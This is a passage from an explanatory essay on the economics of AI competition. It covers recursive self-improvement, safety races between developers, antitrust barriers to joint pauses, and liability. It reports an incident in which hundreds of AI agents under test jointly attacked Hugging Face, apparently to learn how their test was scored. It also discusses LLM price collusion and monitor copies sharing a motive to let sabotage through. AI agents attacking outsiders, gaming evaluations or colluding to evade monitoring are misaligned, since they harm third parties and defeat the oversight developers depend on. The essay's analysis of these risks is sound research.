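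Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson about most of what widens or narrows such gaps, including leaks, unequal resources and whether winning one round helps with the next. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further progress. He thought this, together with the advantage winners carry forward, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Engelbart's tools didn't change his engineers' brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the designer. He also noted that any number of competitors can use a good idea, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs off them.

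Hanson can cite far more precedents than Yudkowsky, but in nearly all of them people invented something that other people could copy. Yudkowsky's precedents are few, though Hanson grants him a striking one: our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form that arose on Earth. The number of precedents on each side can't settle which kind of innovation AI will be.

### When self-improvement accelerates

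Part of the disagreement can be stated as a condition that is measurable in principle. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when an AI developer finds a way to train an equally capable AI with half the computing power. The developer can then use the same chips to train a better AI, which may help find the next improvement sooner.

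The next doubling is also a bigger job. Going from an efficiency of 1 to 2 takes a gain of 1, and going from 2 to 4 takes a gain of 2. With the number of people and chips held fixed, growth therefore accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles the pace at which further gains arrive. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. The later ones depend on how much each doubling multiplies that pace:

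| Doubling | Pace multiplied by 2.5 | Pace multiplied by 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.6 months | 15 months |
| Third | 7.7 months | 18.8 months |
| Fourth | 6.1 months | 23.4 months |

In the middle column, each doubling takes four-fifths as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. That is physically impossible, so the multiplier must eventually drop below 2, but efficiency might rise enormously first. In the right-hand column, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly unless people add researchers or chips.

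Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in elasticities, which are percentage changes in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another. In simplified notation, growth accelerates if

*d* + *r* × *c* > 1.

Here *d* is the direct effect of past progress on the pace of new discoveries, *r* is the effect of AI capability on that pace, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on AI capability. If *d* is 0.4, *r* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the total is 0.9 and growth fades. If AI takes over more of the research and *r* rises to 0.8, the total is 1.2 and growth accelerates.

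In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, which fits Hanson's reading of history. Most industries have little or nothing corresponding to *r* × *c*, because a better product, such as better wheat, does not do the research needed to improve it further. Yudkowsky's term "recursivity" refers roughly to *r* × *c*, and the debate depends on how large it is.

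Progress can speed up even if research productivity falls. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that more contributors can work in parallel and reuse each other's results. If each improvement takes twice as much work but there are five times as many AI researchers, improvements arrive two and a half times as often.

### How far ahead is the leader?

The evidence so far seems to fit Hanson's picture of many rivals better. Epoch AI ranks language models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks.

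That count makes the race look closer than it was, because it includes models that replaced another model from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI was in front for more than six months without a break. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

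Followers have stayed fairly close too. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 index points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that time, with a range of four to 14.

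These rankings would miss an UberTool, because a company that kept its best model for its own research might be much further ahead than its public products suggest.

A few companies could also come to dominate without runaway self-improvement. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that an AI company can sell to the whole world over the internet, and that one general system can replace many kinds of mental work. If building such systems continues to require huge investment and secret knowledge, he thinks the global economy could become more concentrated than ever. He says this depends on how cheaply others can catch up. A four-month lag suggests that model quality doesn't yet give the leaders much protection from rivals.

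### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though it calls fully autonomous self-improvement "not inevitable". Cunningham and colleagues collect figures published by developers. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview increased their productivity about fourfold. In comparisons of research decisions, the same model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

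None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, people are poor judges of their own productivity, and a hundredfold increase could be from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent. The companies also benefit from appearing to be ahead.

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless use the fourfold figure for a rough test. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so 1 per cent more effort has come with about 1 per cent more efficiency. One extra point on Epoch's index corresponds to about 15 per cent more efficiency. So for the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

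Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. A fourfold gain in research productivity over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. The paper concludes that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, especially as the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

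This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. The 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the gains were probably rising. If the first eight points had each added 4 per cent and the last eight 14 per cent, the average would be the same, but the loop would now be close to sustaining itself. The threshold is uncertain too. The paper uses a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, but it also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If the later estimate is right and research effort only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that effort has been growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, two of the paper's authors say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

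An acceleration also might not last. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI researchers find a way to run one of them with almost no computing power, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving until somebody makes the other more efficient. Experiments could be a bottleneck of this kind. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and the rest on the final training of its products. A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

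### Would a faster phase leave the others behind?

The small leads of 2023 to 2026 are a poor guide to what would happen if the feedback became strong, because it was weak in those years. In the earlier example, a rival four months late was at most 40 improvements behind. If the leader's AIs began to find 100 improvements a month, the same delay would leave the rival up to 400 behind. The leader might use some of that time to get things that a rival can't copy, such as chips, customers or control of other people's computers. Whitfill and Wu quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

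The delay might also get longer. Human researchers spread ideas when they change jobs, publish papers and talk to friends at other companies. AI researchers that work inside one company do none of this unless somebody lets them, so automating research could stop much of the leakage that Hanson's argument relies on. But a rival four months behind would reach the point of acceleration four months later, and it could catch up if the leader had run short of chips or data by then.

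An AI system could have a large lead in research without having one in everything else. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to speed up first on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and perhaps much less on messier work. A system years ahead of its rivals in software might have no more factories or robots than they do. It could still be dangerous, since so much else runs on software, and Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power.

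Economic arguments therefore don't let us predict either outcome with much confidence. There should be many AIs of similar strength if progress depends on many small insights that leak, but one AI or one developer could get far ahead of the others if most of the insights come from AIs inside one company and stay there.

### Rivals that keep a bargain without making one

Having many sellers in a market does not guarantee that they compete. The owners of two petrol stations on the same road can keep their prices high without discussing it. Each knows that if they cut their price today, the other will match it tomorrow, and both will earn less from then on. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is harder to stop than an ordinary cartel because there may be no meeting or message for a court to examine.

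ASIs that taxed people could do the same. Suppose two of them each take 40 a year from the people in their territory. Either could cut its taxes, attract the other's people and collect 60 this year. The other would then cut its own taxes, and each would get 10 a year from the second year on. Keeping taxes high is the better choice if

40 / (1 − δ) ≥ 60 + 10δ / (1 − δ),

which means a discount factor of at least 0.4. With ten ASIs, one that cut its taxes could attract people from nine others and might collect 300 in the first year. It would then need a discount factor of about 0.9 to leave its taxes alone. More rivals make collusion harder, but very patient ASIs could still sustain it. Patience made Thompson's ASI tax people instead of robbing them, and here it stops ASIs from competing to tax them less.

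Computer programs have learned to collude in this way without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate. They tried different prices and gradually came to favour those that had earned more profit. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically charged well above the competitive price and earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and over the following rounds both returned to roughly their earlier prices. The theory of collusion predicts this pattern of punishment and forgiveness. With three or four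 sellers, profits were lower but still well above the competitive level.

A company would lose a lot of money if it let a program practise for hundreds of thousands of rounds in a real shop, but language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a copy of a language model set each seller's prices. Each copy saw past prices and profits and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within a few hundred rounds, the models were charging more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions considerably affected how far prices rose above that level, and the researchers found signs that the models kept prices up partly to avoid a price war.

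There is also some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from changes in how they set prices, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

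The experiments undermine the idea that AIs competing for the same customers will protect those customers. But setting a high price is very different from attacking people. The sellers in these markets could see each other's prices and respond within a round, which makes collusion unusually easy. AIs that planned to rob people would have to trust each other when one of them might gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

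AIs that could negotiate openly might make binding agreements to share the proceeds of a risky venture, one of Yudkowsky's additions to Hanson's list. Such agreements would leave the competitors more equal afterwards, making it less likely that one AI ruled the others. They would also help the AIs act together against humans, since each AI would know its share in advance.

There is now at least one case of AI agents acting together on a large scale against people's wishes. METR's August 2026 report describes an incident in July in which about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part together in an unauthorised attack on another company, Hugging Face. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored, so this was not a bid for power. Even so, the incident is troubling for the hope that a large number of AIs will keep each other in check, since hundreds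 of other agents did not prevent the attack.

### A million copies of one model

A company that runs a million copies of one model has a million AIs in the sense that they can do a million jobs at once. But the copies may all share one set of goals, and if they do, they represent only one interest.

This especially weakens Assadi's argument about property, which relies on each AI fearing that its property might be taken next. A copy that cared only about the total number of paperclips wouldn't mind losing its zinc to another copy that could use it better. His argument requires several AIs that would each regard the others' gains as their own losses.

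Copies of one AI make poor monitors for a similar reason. Suppose a developer has three AIs check every piece of work, and each misses 20 per cent of attempts at sabotage. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same attempt only 0.8 per cent of the time. If they are copies with identical blind spots, the second and third checks add nothing and the figure stays at 20 per cent. If the monitors are also copies of the model that does the work, and that model has a reason to let sabotage through, the monitors may share that reason and miss far more.

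Copies of an AI can still neglect or compete with each other, and different instructions, owners and memories could make them diverge further over time. But neglecting another copy does not make an AI an ally of humans, and nobody would choose to rely on such conflicts for protection.

A cautious company might pay for a rival's model to check its own, because models from different developers are less likely to share the same flaws. How much this helps depends on how different the two models are. If their developers trained them on mostly the same text with similar methods, both could have the same flaws, and the company would have to test for this rather than assume that models from different developers have different flaws.

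## Why competing developers take too much risk, and who pays

A company with rivals can use their models to check its own, but it also has a reason to hurry. The developer that spends the least on safety may finish first.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10. A disaster would cost each of them 50, whichever of them caused it. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 2 per cent, so each can expect

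0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 50 = 3.9.

If one cuts its spending on safety, it wins for certain, but the risk rises to 7 per cent. If both cut, they are level again and the risk is 12 per cent. A's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3.9 / 3.9 | −3.5 / 5.8 |
| A cuts safety | 5.8 / −3.5 | −1.6 / −1.6 |

A does better by cutting, whatever B does. It gets 5.8 instead of 3.9 if B is careful, and loses 1.6 instead of 3.5 if B cuts. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut and each expects to lose 1.6, although each would gain 3.9 if both took care.

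These figures leave out the harm to everyone else. If a disaster would do 10,000 units of harm to the rest of the world, the expected harm to outsiders rises from 200 when both developers are careful to 1,200 when both cut back on care. This harm doesn't affect the developers' payoffs, so an agreement between the two companies would solve only part of the problem, because they would choose the amount of care that suited them.

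*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that developers or countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing is against a racer's own interest, because speed makes disaster more likely, the prize may be smaller than people think, and racing provokes the other side to race. In the example, cutting safety adds 4.4 to a developer's expected prize and 5 percentage points to the risk of disaster, whether or not the other developer cuts it too. Care is therefore the better choice only if the developer would lose at least 88 in a disaster, since 5 per cent of 88 is 4.4. A chief executive who expected to die in the disaster might well put the loss above that, but one who thought that cutting safety added only 1 percentage point to the risk would have to put the loss at 440 or more to prefer care.

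### How the rivals' number, enmity and knowledge change the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

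A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases it has only made its own AI more dangerous. It stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

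*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*).

If this is more than 1, the team takes full precautions. More rivals lower *s* because a team that would probably not have won anyway has less to lose by being careless.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when each knows everybody's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

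| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams both raise the risk in every column that shows any risk. Surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so it takes few if a rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that take risks.

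That leads to an exception. If μ is 4 and *e* is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be one of the weak ones that took more risk.

The finding about knowledge depends on how decisive the race is. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that rivals who learn about each other may also discover that they are far apart and stop competing so hard. It finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. The 2013 model assumes such a race, since the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin.

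### Rivals who can see each other stop

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can slow down in response to a rival. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms develop their technology for as long as they like. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on how advanced the leader's technology is. A firm that stops runs no further risk from its own work and keeps earning money from what it has already built.

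Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2 per cent through better products and by a further 3 per cent through customers taken from an equally advanced rival. While the monthly risk is below 5 per cent, each firm wants to continue whatever the other does. Once the risk reaches 5 per cent, a firm that sees its rival stop gains nothing by continuing, so it stops too. The rival knows this and can safely stop first, so neither goes past 5 per cent. A firm without rivals would stop at 2 per cent. The 5 per cent limit may also be much higher than the public would like, because the firms count only their own profits.

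This good outcome depends on fast detection and trust. If a firm takes a year to find out that its rival has stopped, the rival loses customers for a year while the danger keeps growing. When detection is slow enough, both firms may race on until disaster is certain. A firm that thinks its rival will never stop has no reason to stop either, however fast detection is. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low, disaster is the only possible outcome. When trust is moderate, the firms might stop at once or never. Faster detection can then do harm, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

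Transparency is therefore dangerous in the 2013 model, where teams learn how capable their rivals are, and helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's, where firms learn whether their rivals have stopped. An inspector who reported only whether a company was training a larger model could provide much of the information about whether it had stopped without revealing how capable it was. But developers in a race have little wish to admit such an inspector, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy.

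### Would fewer developers be safer?

If one of the two companies in the example dropped out, the other would have no competitor. It would expect 8.8 from being careful and 5.8 from cutting safety, so it would be careful. The company that left would lose 1 on average, instead of 1.6 in the race. But each company would much prefer that the other leave.

Leaving the race helps less when many companies are in it. Suppose three companies are cutting safety and the risk stays at 12 per cent whether or not one leaves. A company that stays expects to lose about 3.1, while one that leaves expects to lose 6, because it faces the same risk of disaster and has given up its chance of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same pattern in a fuller model. Companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and shift them towards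 speed as the number of companies grows. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if somebody succeeds. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This is an argument for mergers and, less obviously, against some limits on computing power. Extra resources can make firms safer when there are few of them, because they spend some of the money and computing power on safety, but make disaster more likely when there are many. A cautious public project could also make private firms more careful, as could one company's promise to go slowly, if its rivals believed it. OpenAI made a similar promise in its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). It said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values,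 and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first.

A larger field also contains more people who might misjudge the danger. If each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a lethal system is safe, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 10 per cent with two developers and 40 per cent with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

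The main weakness of the case for fewer developers is that a monopolist still ignores the harm to outsiders. If skipping some tests brought the product out sooner and raised the prize from 10 to 14, a lone developer's expected payoff would be 9.5 if it cut safety and 8.8 if it took care. A monopolist would also have great power over its customers and government. No other developer's model would be available to check its own, and if the remaining developer were the most reckless one, there would be no careful competitor to turn to. Reducing the number of developers makes sense only if somebody can supervise those that remain.

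### What developers did in 2026

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards alone. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

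This is close to the reasoning in the example, where a careful company with a careless rival expects to lose 3.5 instead of 1.6. The promises that Anthropic kept also resemble how developers behave in the models. It will delay a highly capable system if it has a significant lead, much as the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* takes more care the further ahead it is. It will also match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all the relevant ones can make a good case that their systems are safe, the kind of conditional restraint Fudenberg and Koh describe. But a company that wanted to race anyway could give the same reasons. The original promise was also weaker than it seemed. An insider's post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy had always let Anthropic withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

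OpenAI's behaviour fits the simple race less well. In the example, a company that is careful on its own gives up the whole prize, but OpenAI slowed down without waiting for a rival to stop first. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In September the Associated Press reported a further pause in training, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a later model.

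At least two explanations fit the same economic argument if the losses differ in size. First, OpenAI's own agents had caused the incident, so the company faced investigations, alarmed customers and the prospect of worse, which increased its private loss from carelessness. Second, a pause of a few weeks sets a company back much less than losing a race outright. Neither explanation suggests that OpenAI would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

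In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was speeding up its own development faster than safety research could keep up, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown that the industry's safeguards were inadequate. His first proposal was to place independent evaluators inside each company, with access similar to employees'. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposals within hours.

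Developers who would slow down only if the others did should welcome a plan like this. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", a remark Fudenberg and Koh use to introduce their model. Embedded evaluators could provide the fast, trustworthy news of a rival's conduct that the model requires. But developers give up almost nothing by praising the idea, so their endorsements are weak evidence that any of them would stop.

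Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down. He may believe the risk is small, or his view may reflect Meta's position, because a company that is behind its competitors loses more from a pause that preserves the current ranking.

The models treat each company as one person, so they miss how employees' interests differ from the company's. Most employees would receive only a small share of the prize and would die in the disaster like anyone else, so their interests are closer to the public's than the company's are. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, partly because he thought the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030. One resignation changes little if the company can hire a replacement, but many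 at once could slow it down.

### When slowing down together is illegal

American law may forbid the obvious way out of the race, a pause that every developer joins. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to produce less, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could easily see a joint pause as an agreement to produce less.

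A company that pauses on its own is legally safe because it has made no agreement with anyone. For a joint pause to work, developers need to commit themselves, notify each other, verify that the others have stopped and punish those that cheat, but each of these steps is evidence of an agreement and so adds to the legal risk. The pause would be easier to defend if each developer signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test models and order the pauses. Even then, a failed test at one company would hold back another company's product.

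Judges might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In a case Felstead describes, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would harm people outside the market. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

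Antitrust law's suspicion of agreements to slow down has a sound economic basis. Suppose two developers each spend $5 billion a year on training new models, and their subscribers would pay the same next year for the old ones. If both skip a year of training, each saves $5 billion, whether or not anyone is safer. A pact to slow down can therefore be profitable, as a cartel can, and outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart.

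On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the other executives' posts as acceptance, according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. The complaint quotes Amodei's statement that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust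 Class Action*, 2026).

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies could already work together on safety without an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both views, and adds that the government's existing guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development. Kanter may be right about joint testing, but it's still unclear whether companies could legally agree to pause development without an exemption.

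A law requiring every developer to stop at a given danger threshold would avoid the problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would also escape the prisoner's dilemma. In the example, a rule that made both companies careful would raise each one's payoff from −1.6 to 3.9. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this is why companies sometimes ask for regulation, according to the Harris School of Public Policy. When Amodei called in June for mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's position. Either motive could lead a company to support the same bill, so a better test of motive is whether the company supports rules that are stricter for large developers than for small ones.

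### Why liability may not be enough

Economists usually recommend dealing with an external cost by making whoever causes it pay. If a court could charge the developers in the example for the full 10,000 that a disaster would cost outsiders, taking care would easily be their better choice. Liability of only 38 would raise each developer's own loss from 50 to the threshold of 88.

Legal liability may add nothing to a developer's expected loss, because a company cannot lose more than it has. A company that cannot pay the damages a court would award is called judgment-proof. If a company owns 50 and a disaster would already wipe that out, a verdict of 10,000 adds nothing to its loss. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that an AI that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the developer would have no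 financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or ten million. Liability could not be enforced at all after human extinction, because no plaintiffs or courts would remain.

American law also makes smaller claims difficult. Weil's summary of his work, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, notes that victims generally have to prove negligence. That is hard when nobody knows what counts as reasonable care with a new kind of system. Weil would make developers strictly liable, so they would pay for the harm their systems caused no matter how careful they had been.

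### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil mainly proposes collecting some of the damages for a catastrophe before it happens. If an AI caused harm that a company could pay for, but the same conduct could have caused harm too large for it to pay for, the company would owe punitive damages that reflect the larger risk.

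Suppose a developer that cuts safety has a 25 per cent chance of causing a small accident, and a careful one has none. Cutting safety also adds 5 points to the risk of disaster. To make up for the missing 38, the law has to impose an expected cost of

0.05 × 38 = 1.9.

Since an accident happens a quarter of the time, the punitive damages have to be 1.9 / 0.25 = 7.6 per accident. A company with assets of 50 can pay that. Cutting safety is then worth 3.9 instead of 5.8 if the rival is careful, and −3.5 instead of −1.6 if it is not, the same as taking care. Damages above 7.6 make care the better choice.

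Damages that covered the whole harm to outsiders would be far larger. Five per cent of 10,000 is 500, so they would have to be 2,000 for each accident, more than any company in the example could pay. Near-miss damages can change a close decision, but they don't make developers give the world's interests the same weight as their own.

The proposal also works only if small accidents are fairly common. If carelessness caused one only 1 per cent of the time, the damages would have to be 190, which is again more than the company has. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that his scheme deters large disasters only when they are associated with more likely small ones. An AI that behaved well until it could not be stopped, as in Paul Christiano's scenario, would cause no earlier small accidents for courts to punish.

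Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the United States and China as rivals that both suffer from a disaster, whichever of them causes it. Tan finds that smaller disasters don't slow the race, because the prize for winning is just as large as before. In the model, the race stops only if a developer is made to bear enough of the loss privately.

### Compulsory insurance and slower adoption

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer has money that the developer lacks, and it collects premiums before any disaster. Suppose each developer must buy a policy that pays victims 38 after a disaster. Cutting safety raises the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points, so a well-informed insurer would charge 1.9 more for the policy,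 just enough to cancel the developer's gain from cutting safety.

The insurer has to know how careful the developer is, and it has no past disasters on which to base the price. Insurers can also go bankrupt. A policy covering 38 deaths is realistic, but no insurance company could pay for a million, so insurance mostly raises the number of deaths at which liability stops working.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be dangerous. They assume that people learn about the danger over time and that some of the harm is irreversible. They find that adoption should be gradual, and that faster progress can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

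Suppose a technology would earn 10 in its first year but has a 10 per cent chance of causing irreversible damage worth 150. A year's study would reveal whether it would cause the damage. Waiting costs 10 and avoids an expected loss of 15, so society should wait. Companies that would pay only a third of the damage expect to lose 5 from it, which is less than the 10 they would give up by waiting, so they adopt the technology at once. A tax or a temporary ban could correct this.

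The main objection to relying on slower adoption to reduce the risk from ASI is that the danger may arise before adoption. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk comes from developing the technology, and an ASI that escaped from a laboratory could do harm before hospitals and banks had adopted it. Slower adoption would give people more time to notice harms from use, and it might reduce the revenue that funds the race. But it could do little about a developer that used its best model only for its own research.

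### Rules, audits and fines

Weil's critics Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should play a supporting role, filling gaps until regulators can act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, the risk that developers impose on others. He is right about the aim, but regulators can act before an accident, which courts usually cannot do. Regulators can also require care from a company that could not pay for the harm its carelessness might cause.

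The laws passed so far mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act is similar and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The main duties in both laws apply to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, although Lawfare reports that start-ups doubt that this threshold spares them the cost of complying.

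If the prize of 10 in the example stands for $10 billion, a developer does better to take care once the expected penalty for cutting safety reaches $1.9 billion. A fine of $1 million is about one two-thousandth of that. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for makers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, that is up to $1.2 billion, though the expected penalty is lower if regulators might miss the violation. The EU's voluntary code of practice also calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models.

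On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that provides for outside auditors. It is voluntary, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. Another difficulty, according to Legal 500, is that the government invited companies to regulate themselves together while some were being sued for allegedly doing so, and gave them no immunity.

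## Weighing growth against the chance of extinction

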